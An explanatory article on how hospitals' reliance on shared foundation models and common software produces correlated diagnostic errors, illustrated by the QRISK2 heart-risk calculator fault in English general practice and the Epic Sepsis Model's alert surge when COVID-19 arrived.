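# Shared foundation models in medical diagnosis: correlated errors and why emergencies magnify them

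## What it means for hospitals to share a model

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Examples include the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and image models that researchers adapt to read X-rays, retinal photographs or tissue slides. Such models can suggest a diagnosis, propose a test or a drug, summarise a patient's notes, or answer a question that the patient types at home. When many hospitals rely on one model, or on several models with a common origin, a single flaw can produce the same wrong answer in all of them at about the same time. Sharing also has advantages, since a good model can raise the standard of care wherever hospitals use it, and one repair can reach every user. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the hospitals share and who checks the results,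 and an epidemic can change the balance.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) proposed the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from a Stanford University research centre. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the common base for others. During pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text or images, using a task that needs no human labelling, such as predicting a missing word in a sentence. Someone then adapts the model to a particular job, either by training it a little further on examples of that job (fine-tuning) or by writing instructions for it (prompting). Pretraining costs a great deal and adaptation comparatively little. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that these costs push the market for the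 most capable models towards a very small number of suppliers. A firm that sells software to hospitals therefore has a strong reason to start from another company's base model.

Bommasani and colleagues called this convergence homogenisation. From the 1990s, machine learning let very different applications use the same learning procedure. After about 2010, deep learning let them use the same network design, and foundation models now let them use the same trained network. By 2021 nearly all the leading language systems were descended from a handful of models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. An improvement in the base model can quickly reach every system built on it, but so can a defect, which makes the base model a single point of failure. Bommasani and colleagues compared such a defect to a faulty part fitted to many cars or aircraft.

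Health care was one of the report's main examples. The health-care chapter predicted that foundation models would work with the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or practice keeps patient data, and suggest tests, diagnoses and treatments. It also predicted uses in pandemics, from reading chest X-rays automatically to answering the public's questions. But it listed adjusting to a new disease, such as COVID-19, among the problems that still needed research. The report said little about how often adapted versions actually fail together, beyond calling for more research, and it acknowledged that developers might remove an inherited fault during adaptation.

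### Three kinds of sharing

Hospitals can share a model in three ways, and not all of them show on the invoice.

The simplest way for hospitals to share a model is to license the same product. If two hospitals use the same program to read chest scans, a given scan will get the same reading at both, apart from differences in local settings such as the score at which an alarm sounds.

Competing vendors can also sell products that look different and were fine-tuned on different data but started from the same pretrained base model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that insurers who buy from several vendors do not reduce the part of the risk that comes from the common base. It also notes that separate fine-tuning can turn the same underlying error into different consequences, so products with a common base, in hospitals as in insurance, will not necessarily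 make identical decisions. Still, *Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that research systems for medical images did badly on the same cases far more consistently when they had a common base. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with finance, describes dependence on the same few models as something that individual firms can neither see from their own position nor remove with their own controls, and a hospital's purchasing department may be no better placed to do either.

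Finally, developers can train separate models on the same data. Bommasani and colleagues noted that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, often recognise cows partly by the green grass behind them. A new network trained on the same photographs is likely to learn the same shortcut. Medical images with reliable labels are scarce, so developers have good reason to reuse the same public collections. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a "component sharing hypothesis", the idea that a common base model or common training data makes separate systems fail the same people. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that the training data of foundation models already overlap heavily, so models from unrelated suppliers may be less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*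 (2025) reports similar mistakes across different language models, particularly the more accurate ones.

### Monoculture, correlated errors and common-mode failure

Algorithmic monoculture is the general term for many decision-makers relying on the same model, or on models with shared parts or training data. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy the whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence from a system in real use, though in recruitment rather than medicine. It covers about 3.4 million job applicants whom one vendor's algorithms assessed for 156 employers. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict.

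The data cannot show how many of those rejections were mistakes. Outcome homogenisation occurs when the same people repeatedly get wrong results from systems that ought to be separate. A case that every available system gets wrong is called a systemic failure. For a patient, this means that a second and third hospital repeat the first one's error.

Correlated errors fall on the same cases more often than they would if the systems failed independently. The term covers any cause, whereas common-mode failure, an engineering term, means that many sites or components fail together because of one thing. Duplication does not protect against common-mode failure. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) considers a safety design in which two neural networks process the same input and another component, the voter, compares their outputs. If the networks are identical, the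 comparison can reveal only random faults, such as radiation flipping a bit in the hardware. The voter can't detect a mistake in what the networks have learned, because both make it. To catch that kind of mistake, the designer needs two networks that differ.

### What correlation does to a second opinion

Suppose that two readers examine the same patients, all of whom have the disease in question. A reader may be a doctor or a program. Each misses a share p of the cases. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss, known as the double-fault rate, is p × p. If the misses are related, that product needs a correction, the covariance, as *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) sets out for pairs of classifiers. For two readers with the same miss rate the covariance equals r·p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when they err independently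 and 1 when they miss exactly the same cases. So:

double-fault rate = p² + r·p(1 − p)

At r = 1 the two terms add up to p, as they should. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) gives a consistent result for fully correlated classifiers with 60% accuracy, a covariance of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4).

Now take p = 10%. Then p² is 1% and p(1 − p) is 9%. Independent readers both miss 1% of cases. With r = 0.5 they both miss 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%, and if they are the same model they both miss 10%. For 1,000 patients with the disease, the counts are these:

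| Error correlation | Both readers miss | Only one misses | At least one catches | Average misses per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 10 | 180 | 990 | 100 |
| r = 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 945 | 100 |
| r = 1 (same model) | 100 | 0 | 900 | 100 |

Correlation between readers' errors changes how the errors cluster and whether a second opinion catches them, but not their average number. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) shows that the average error rate equals the rate at which both readers are wrong plus half the rate at which they disagree. After one reader has missed a case, an independent second reader catches it nine times in ten. At an error correlation of 0.5, the second reader catches it 45% of the time, and a second copy of the same model never does. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* shows that combining classifiers brings no improvement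 when their errors have a correlation of 1. Disagreement is also useful because staff can send disputed cases for another look, but at a correlation of 1 the readers never disagree.

Ten hospitals could use ten different models, each of which misses a different one of ten equally common diseases. They would then misdiagnose one case in ten, and the rate would be the same if they all switched to one of those models. With different models, a patient misdiagnosed at one hospital could get the right diagnosis at another. After the switch, no hospital would correctly diagnose patients with the disease that the shared model misses. If that disease suddenly became the most common, the hospitals would also misdiagnose more cases in total than they would with different models.

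Two readers who share nothing can also miss the same cases, because some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose half the patients are easy, with a 2% chance of a miss, and half are hard, with an 18% chance. Each reader still misses 10% overall, but two separate readers both miss 1.64% of patients instead of 1%, which corresponds to an r of about 0.07. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models agree "too much" only relative to a stated idea of independence and a choice of models and test items. So a measured correlation between two medical systems does not by itself prove that they share a harmful part.

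Higher correlation does not always mean more missed diagnoses. The formula holds the miss rate p fixed, but hospitals may well adopt a shared model because it misses less. A shared model with a 5% miss rate leaves 5% of patients undiagnosed. That is slightly better than two different readers that each miss 10%, with r at 0.5, since both miss the same 5.5% of patients. It is much worse than two independent readers with the same 10% miss rate, which both miss only 1%. The comparison is slightly too favorable to pairs of readers because it leaves out false alarms, and a hospital that acts whenever either reader sees disease will act on the false alarms of both.

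Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, go further in defence of sharing. Their main setting is hiring, where a fixed number of jobs leaves a fixed number of people without one, whichever algorithms the firms use. Diagnosis has no such limit, because recognising one patient's heart attack does not prevent another's from being recognised, so the number of patients whom every reader misses can rise with correlation. They accept that correlation can have the same effect in a hypothetical job market where every candidate above a set score gets hired, and a diagnostic cut-off is much closer to that case. They also argue that a fault may be easier to detect and remove when all the outcomes depend on one algorithm, which does apply to diagnosis.

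### Ways a shared system can fail

A flaw can enter during training, at installation or years later.

- A model can have a learned blind spot, as did a risk algorithm described in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, which covered about 200 million Americans and used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, so that it picked out too few Black patients for extra help.
- An integration fault arises when the model is sound but the software around it supplies wrong data, an error that the model itself is unlikely to detect, as *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare* warns.
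- Dataset shift is a change in patients, diseases or records that makes a model meet data unlike its training data, and *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem* gives sepsis models during the COVID-19 pandemic as the well-known example.
- A bad update introduces a new error, and every customer who installs it receives that error at about the same time.
- Corrupted training data, whether through accident or sabotage, can distort a base model's outputs and, as Vipra and Korinek note, those of its fine-tuned versions.
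- An outage takes the system away from every dependent site together, as in the 2024 failure that is the subject of *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*.
- The model's own outputs can return as training data when clinicians file its conclusions in patient records and developers later train on those records, a loop that Bommasani and colleagues presented as a source of improvement but that can recycle errors just as well.

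Staff discover an outage within minutes, but a blind spot can last for years because each clinician sees only a few of the affected patients, and those cases look like ordinary bad luck. A doctor with a mistaken habit harms only their own patients, whereas *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* notes that a harmful AI error can do more damage than any one clinician could.

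All of this can happen with simpler software too. As of December 2026, there is no well-documented case of a medical foundation model giving the same wrong diagnosis or prescription across a whole country, so the cases that follow include documented incidents with older, simpler software. They are a fair guide to how one error reaches many sites, but they probably make the error look easier to find than it would be in a foundation model. An engineer can read a risk formula line by line, and nobody can yet do that with a foundation model.

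## A faulty heart-risk calculator in English general practice, 2009 to 2016

In spring 2016, family doctors (GPs) in England learned that a heart-risk calculator in their record software had been giving some patients wrong scores, partly because of faults dating from 2009. The calculator, QRISK2, uses a fixed formula rather than a foundation model. GPs use its score to decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke by lowering cholesterol. About a third of practices ran the software, so one mistake could distort prescribing at thousands of them.

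### From risk factors to a prescription

QRISK2 estimates a person's percentage chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and always gives the same estimate for the same inputs. Its developers introduced it in 2008 and then recalibrated it every year to keep up with changes such as the decline in smoking, according to their paper *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*. *Maternal Cardiovascular Risk Assessment 3-to-11 Years Postpartum* lists the inputs, which include age, sex, ethnicity, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and height, and conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat).

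A treatment threshold turns that percentage into a recommendation. NICE, the body that writes treatment guidance for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, set the threshold for statins at 20% and lowered it to 10% in 2014. Doctors were expected to suggest lifestyle changes first. A score above 20% was also a reason to offer blood pressure drugs to people with mildly raised blood pressure.

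NICE treats the score as an aid to judgement, and GPs did not record one after most cholesterol tests. When they did record a score, they mostly prescribed in line with it. William Beeby, a GP on a committee of the doctors' union, told Pulse, the GP magazine that broke the story, that "it's the tool we've been told to use".

### How a sound formula gave wrong scores

A GP can type a patient's details into the QRISK2 calculator by hand or let the record software fill them in. TPP, which makes the record software SystmOne, took the calculator from another firm, ClinRisk, and adapted it to draw the risk factors directly from the patient's record.

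GP records store diagnoses as codes. QRISK2 used a set called Read 2, while SystmOne used a later set, CTV3, which the research database UK Biobank also documents for the records it receives from TPP. Each Read 2 code that QRISK2 needed therefore had to be matched to the right code in SystmOne. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP attributed the wrong scores to clinical codes that were missing from the tool before TPP built it in, and to further errors introduced by the matching.

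The calculator could therefore miss a disease recorded in the patient's notes, or count a risk factor the patient did not have. The MHRA (2016), the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, confirmed that some scores had been too high and others too low. It did not name the codes, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a condition multiplies ten-year risk by 1.4 and the calculator misses it. A patient with a true risk of 12.6% gets a score of 9%, just below today's threshold for a statin, and may go without one. A patient with a true risk of 30% gets a score of about 21%, which is too low by the same proportion, but the recommendation stays the same. If the calculator wrongly adds the condition, a patient with a true risk of 8% gets a score of 11.2% and may take a statin they do not need.

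*In full*, a letter by David Geddes that NHS England sent to practices in June 2016, explained that the fault affected scores based on details that SystmOne had filled in from the patient's record, and scores that practices used to search their lists for patients at high risk. A GP who cleared the SystmOne form and typed in the details got a correct score.

The fault lay in the calculator's integration with SystmOne, and its errors were perfectly correlated across sites. Two GPs in different parts of the country would have got the same wrong score from the same SystmOne record. A GP using different software could have got the right score, but only by recalculating it, because the old score stayed in the notes when a patient moved.

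### How many patients

The MHRA estimated that the fault could have affected 35% of practices, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients' medication doses* (2016). A Department of Health alert that Pulse obtained put SystmOne's share at 30–40%. That was 2,500 or 2,600 practices.

Published estimates of the number of patients range from 50,000 to nearly 300,000, mostly because they measure different things. In May 2016 Pulse reported that practices were receiving lists of about 20 patients per partner (a GP who co-owns the practice), going back only to October 2015. Practice Index's *Software glitch raises statin doubts* instead reported 20 patients per practice, which across 2,500 practices gives the article's total of 50,000. In June, after the search was extended back to 2009, NHS England told Pulse to expect up to 100 patients in an average practice, or 260,000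 across 2,600 practices. TPP estimated 260,000 to 270,000. By 2017 NHS England had told Pulse that the estimate had risen to nearly 300,000.

Even the highest figure probably leaves out many people who had received a wrong score. TPP compared each patient's old score with a new one and picked out four groups whose treatment might need to change. In the order of priority that Geddes passed on, they were:

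- patients not on a statin whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more, or whose old score was below 20% although they had a condition that calls for a statin whatever the score;
- patients not on a statin whose score had gone from below 10% to between 10% and 20%;
- patients on a statin whose score had dropped from 10% or more to below 10%;
- patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more.

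The invented patient with a true risk of 30% and a score of 21% would normally appear in none of these groups.

The lists also included people whom the fault had not harmed. TPP calculated the new scores from current data, so a patient first scored in 2010 was now six years older, and age alone raises the risk. The threshold had also halved, from 20% to 10%. Someone whose score rose from 9% in 2010 to 12% in 2016 belonged in the second group, but a correct score in 2010 would very probably have been under 20%, so no doctor would have been wrong to withhold a statin then.

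It is not clear how many people got the wrong treatment because of the fault. Digital Health reported that TPP spoke of a "handful" whose score the error had pushed across a threshold, which could mean a handful altogether or in each practice. Five in each practice would make 13,000. NHS England expected that a significant minority of the patients on the lists would need an appointment or new tests. That fits a handful in each practice better, though some of those patients would have needed an appointment or tests anyway because of their age. Pulse's early suggestion that hundreds of thousands might have wrongly received or missed a statin looks much too high. The MHRA called the overall risk to the affected patients low, which is compatible with several thousand wrong decisions, since most of the errors were small. None of these statements includes a count of the heart attacks or side effects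 that followed.

### Why it lasted so long

TPP said that only some of the problems dated back to 2009, so the fault may have grown over time. The announcements included no official explanation, but the nature of the score provides much of one.

A wrong risk score is very hard to detect from a single patient. Of 100 people with a true risk of 12.6%, about 87 will have no heart attack or stroke in ten years, and their doctor will see no sign that a score of 9% was wrong. A GP would need to follow about 250 such patients for a decade to distinguish the two risks from outcomes alone. An average practice had about 100 affected patients over the whole period, roughly one a month, usually divided among several doctors. Because some scores were too high and others too low, a practice's average score might also have looked normal.

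Research on the formula could not reveal the fault either. The QRISK developers and others had done external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or times not used to build it. Those studies showed that the formula worked when it received the right data, but they did not test whether SystmOne supplied that data. Calculating the scores of a few hundred SystmOne patients both automatically and by hand, then looking for differences, would have tested this with much less work. Comparing SystmOne practices with one another would not have revealed the fault, since they all had it.

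TPP itself found the errors in April 2016, according to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), which does not explain what led the company to look. In Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, GP leaders said that pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months before the alert. If so, somebody had doubts well before April, and doctors went on using the calculator with a warning on the screen. The MHRA said it would examine whether the tool had stayed in use too long.

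### Switching it off and reviewing the patients

TPP reported the fault to the Health and Social Care Information Centre, the NHS's data agency. The MHRA learned of it on 26 April, and GPs received a first alert on 29 April. On 11 May the MHRA wrote to practices, telling GPs to stop using the built-in calculator. It also directed TPP to disable the tool as a precaution. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, ordered NHS bodies to pause new contracts with the company. Existing contracts continued, and practices kept the rest of SystmOne.

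TPP, the data agency and the MHRA had produced new code mappings and validated the repaired calculator by 9 June. GPs had been without the built-in version for about a month.

Reviewing the affected patients took much longer. TPP expected staff to handle most cases from the records, without an appointment. Grant Ingrams, a GP on the union's IT subcommittee, disagreed, and told Pulse that any patient whose original treatment decision had been affected would need a consultation. Patients already on a statin were particularly hard to reassess because the drug lowers cholesterol and therefore the score. A new score below 10% could mean that the patient had never needed the drug or that the drug was working. Geddes passed on advice that doctors should explain this uncertainty and let the patient choose whether to stay on the statin or try a period without it.

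Some weeks after the lists went out, about half of the practices had not opened theirs, as NHS England warned in Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. In February 2017 NHS England began a TPP-funded scheme that paid practices £6.50 for each patient on the lists, or about £1.95 million for 300,000 patients. Practices had until 31 October 2017 to start any treatment the reviews called for. Repairing the software had taken about two months, but correcting the error's effects on patients could take a year and a half.

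### What made the repair possible

While the built-in calculator was switched off, GPs could use the one on the QRISK developers' website. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA investigates problems with cardiovascular risk calculator used in GP practices* (2016) reported the regulator's assurance that the fault did not affect the website version. It used the same formula as SystmOne, but doctors typed in the data themselves, so SystmOne's mistaken code mappings did not affect the result. This made the website a good fallback for this fault, but both versions would have been wrong if the mistake had been in the formula.

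Calculating a score on the separate website was also slow. Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns* reports that GPs who use the website for QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, have to enter 22 items by hand and risk making typing errors. NICE prefers QRISK3, but in 2023/24 GPs still calculated 92% of scores, some 8 million, with QRISK2, which was built into their software. Few doctors will choose a separate tool in ordinary times, however good it is, so they are less likely to notice when the built-in one goes wrong.

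The underlying problem persisted in 2023, when EMIS, the other main supplier of GP software in England, told Pulse that QRISK2 still relied on the old Read codes and could miss newer codes in EMIS records. Ardens, a company that makes tools for both suppliers' systems, cites the 2016 incident on its *QRISK3 calculator* support page as a reason for caution about building in the new version.

Central records helped as much as the website did. TPP could search the records of every SystmOne practice, recalculate the scores and give each practice a list of patients. For patients who had since moved to a practice with other software, the NHS data agency used their NHS numbers to find the new practice and sent it the old and new scores. This was possible only because SystmOne had stored each score as a number in an identifiable patient's record. However, TPP did not recalculate the old scores from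 the data of the time, which is one reason the number of wrong prescriptions remains so uncertain.

### If the calculator had been a language model

An engineer can correct the inputs to a fixed formula, run it again and know exactly what the score should have been. A generative model usually makes some choices at random as it writes an answer, so the same notes can produce different advice on two occasions. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the original advice. To investigate an old recommendation, a practice would need the exact input text, the model version and settings, and the original answer. Even then, a second run might not reproduce the first, and staff would have to judge a paragraph of advice, whereas TPP only had to compare two numbers.

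The mistakes can also differ in kind. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a language model that reviewed NHS patients' medicines. The model classed a 67-year-old man's high blood pressure as uncontrolled and recommended a drug for it, based on a clinic reading of 140/90 that was more than 18 months old. His home readings, which the guidelines treat as more accurate, were a healthy 124/76. In another case, the model counted tamsulosin as a blood-pressure drug and recommended stopping it because the patient was taking too many, although doctors prescribe tamsulosin for urinary symptoms caused by the prostate.

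SystmOne applied a correct formula to wrong data, whereas here the model had the data but misjudged what they meant. Correcting a table of codes would not fix that error, and searching for a particular code would not find all the other patients who had received similar advice. Somebody would have to reread the recommendations one by one, or have another model do it, which might make the same mistake.

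## A sepsis alarm used across US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived

In spring 2020 the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm in the record software of hundreds of US hospitals, began to go off much more often, although nobody had changed it. Within a few weeks, COVID-19 had filled the hospitals' beds with patients unlike those whose records the developer had used to build the model. Like QRISK2, the model was a formula rather than a foundation model. Nurses noticed the problem within a month, whereas the QRISK2 fault stayed hidden for years.

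### An alarm inside the record software

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which the body damages its own organs. It accounts for about a third of deaths in US hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids can save patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the first symptoms are vague, and many other illnesses share them.

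Epic Systems sells the EHR that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 it released a sepsis model as part of that software. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, explain that Epic fitted the model to the pooled records of three health-care organisations. Every 15 to 20 minutes the software calculates a score between 0 and 100 for a patient. Items in the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medicines, each raise or lower the score by a fixed amount, and a score at or above a threshold triggers an alert.

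Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6. Hospitals could change the threshold, but they all used the same formula.

### How well it found sepsis

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alarm flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. Both depend on the alarm's threshold, and a lower threshold catches more sepsis but causes more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

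Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In an external validation on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at Michigan Medicine found an AUC of 0.63. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) reports that sensitivity was 33%, positive predictive value was 12%, and the model raised alerts in 18% of stays. Of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, the model caught about 840 and missed about 1,700. It flagged nearly 7,000 patients in total, so doctors had to assess about eight for every case they found. They often already knew the patient had sepsis. Only 183 patients with sepsis had both an alert and late antibiotics, about four a week.

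Epic and the Michigan team disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the results, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. But hospitals want a warning that lets them act sooner than they otherwise would, and the Michigan test comes closer to measuring whether the model provides one.

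The model did poorly elsewhere too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits that began in two Houston emergency departments in 2023. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

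### A model that partly copied the doctors

Kamran and colleagues found one reason for the weak results. They recalculated the AUC for 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, using scores from shorter and shorter parts of each stay. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay and 0.62 with only those from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also removed scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps detect sepsis).

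The model's inputs include antibiotics, which doctors order when they suspect an infection, so the score can rise because a doctor is already worried. In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, a clinician had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

Copying explains only part of the drop, because records also contain less information of every kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so very roughly 0.06 of that drop may come from its reliance on what clinicians had already done.

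This weakens the alarm as a second opinion. An alarm that responds to doctors' suspicions will tend to stay silent for patients doctors have overlooked, and every hospital using the same formula has this weakness.

### Alerts at 24 hospitals

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts between November 2019 and April 2020. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. The researchers used a threshold of 6 throughout, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

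| Week | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of inpatients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Inpatient numbers fell because hospitals had cancelled planned operations to make room. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones.

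Nurses at Michigan Medicine reported that the number of alerts felt untenable, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Only about four of the patients flagged each week had been treated late, so the hospital probably gave up little by pausing the alerts.

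### Dataset shift or sicker patients?

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses Michigan's decision as an example of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Dataset shift can come from a change in technology, such as a new laboratory test, or in behaviour, such as what doctors order. At Michigan it came from a change in the patients. Before 2020, a fever in an inpatient was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Then large numbers of patients arrived with a fever from COVID-19, but the formula still used fever in the same way.

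As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 inpatients have a combination of signs just enough to trigger the alarm, and 12 of them have bacterial sepsis. Then 200 COVID-19 patients arrive with the same signs, and 4 of them also have bacterial sepsis. The alarm now goes off for 300 patients, of whom 16 have bacterial sepsis, so its positive predictive value has dropped from 12% to about 5%. The same signs produce the same score as they did a year earlier, but that score now corresponds to a much lower risk of bacterial sepsis.

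Alternatively, the alarm may have gone off more because patients were sicker. Cancelling planned operations removed many of the healthiest inpatients, and more than a quarter of those in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. The counts allow a partial test. If only patients without alerts had left and all 953 daily alerts had continued, the share of patients with an alert would have risen from 9% to 14% (953 out of 6,634), but it rose to 21%. The loss of healthier patients therefore explains less than half of the rise in the share, and it cannot explain the 410 extra alerts a day, which must have come from new arrivals or from patients who got worse.

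Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure their accuracy, so their count doesn't show whether the extra alerts were right. Severe COVID-19 is an infection that can damage organs, so some of these patients would have met the definition of sepsis. Alerts for those patients might still have been of little use, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues called the alerts spurious. A few months later, Wong and colleagues said only that dataset shift could have caused the increase, although Singh was an author of both papers.

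Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This is evidence against a general failure of the model, but the AUC measures only ranking. If COVID-19 added five points to every infected patient's score, the ranking among those patients would stay the same, but many more of them would pass the threshold of 6. The most likely explanation for the difference in alerts is a combination of sicker patients and a change in the sepsis risk that a given score indicated.

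Dataset shift is often much slower. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 at a Boston hospital and tested them on later patients. Of the four prediction tasks, performance fell most on sepsis, where AUC had dropped by 0.09 by 2017–2019. That meant about one more missed case for every 11 patients with sepsis. Training methods meant to make the models more robust did not help.

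It is also hard to guess which changes will matter. According to *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a switch to a more sensitive test for heart damage at two hospitals caused no shift, but changes in how often another hospital ran two other blood tests did. A hospital that monitors its model's gradual decline may have years to retrain it, but in 2020 the share of patients with alerts more than doubled in three weeks.

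### More alarms when staff had least time

Even if the model was as accurate as before, the extra alerts were a burden. If 12% of alerts were correct both before and after COVID-19 arrived, false alarms across the 24 hospitals would have risen from about 840 to 1,200 a day. To keep them at 840, 38% of the later alerts would have had to be correct, more than three times the earlier share. These estimates are rough because the 12% figure comes from Michigan and counts each hospital stay once.

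Staff have to check each alert, and if they see too many false ones they may start to ignore the true ones, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues did not measure fatigue, but Singh told the University of Michigan that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. In normal times, a hospital might find extra staff to deal with a troublesome alarm. In spring 2020, COVID-19 raised the number of alerts in hospitals across several states while their nurses were coping with the first wave of patients. Unlike a coding fault such as the one in QRISK2, which can appear at any time, an epidemic disrupts a shared model just when hospitals are busiest, and it can do so at all of them.

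Too many alerts are easy to notice. If COVID-19 had instead lowered patients' scores, the alarm would have issued fewer alerts, and nurses would have had no reason to complain. Before the pandemic, the model was already missing two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan, which researchers discovered only by checking its scores against patients' records.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up fixed amounts, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and the new version did better at every site. It also relied less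 on what doctors had already done. When only scores from before a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test were counted, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

For a fair comparison between sites, the researchers chose thresholds at which the alarm would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Positive predictive value | Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours |
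|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Each hospital needs to test the alarm on its own patients. A threshold that suits Emory would miss many more cases at Michigan. The best ranking of patients by risk also doesn't guarantee the fewest false alarms per flagged patient. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

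Retraining should make the hospitals' errors less alike, but the hospitals still share Epic's design and its limits. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases were in this category, and Wong and colleagues excluded such cases from their results at all four sites.

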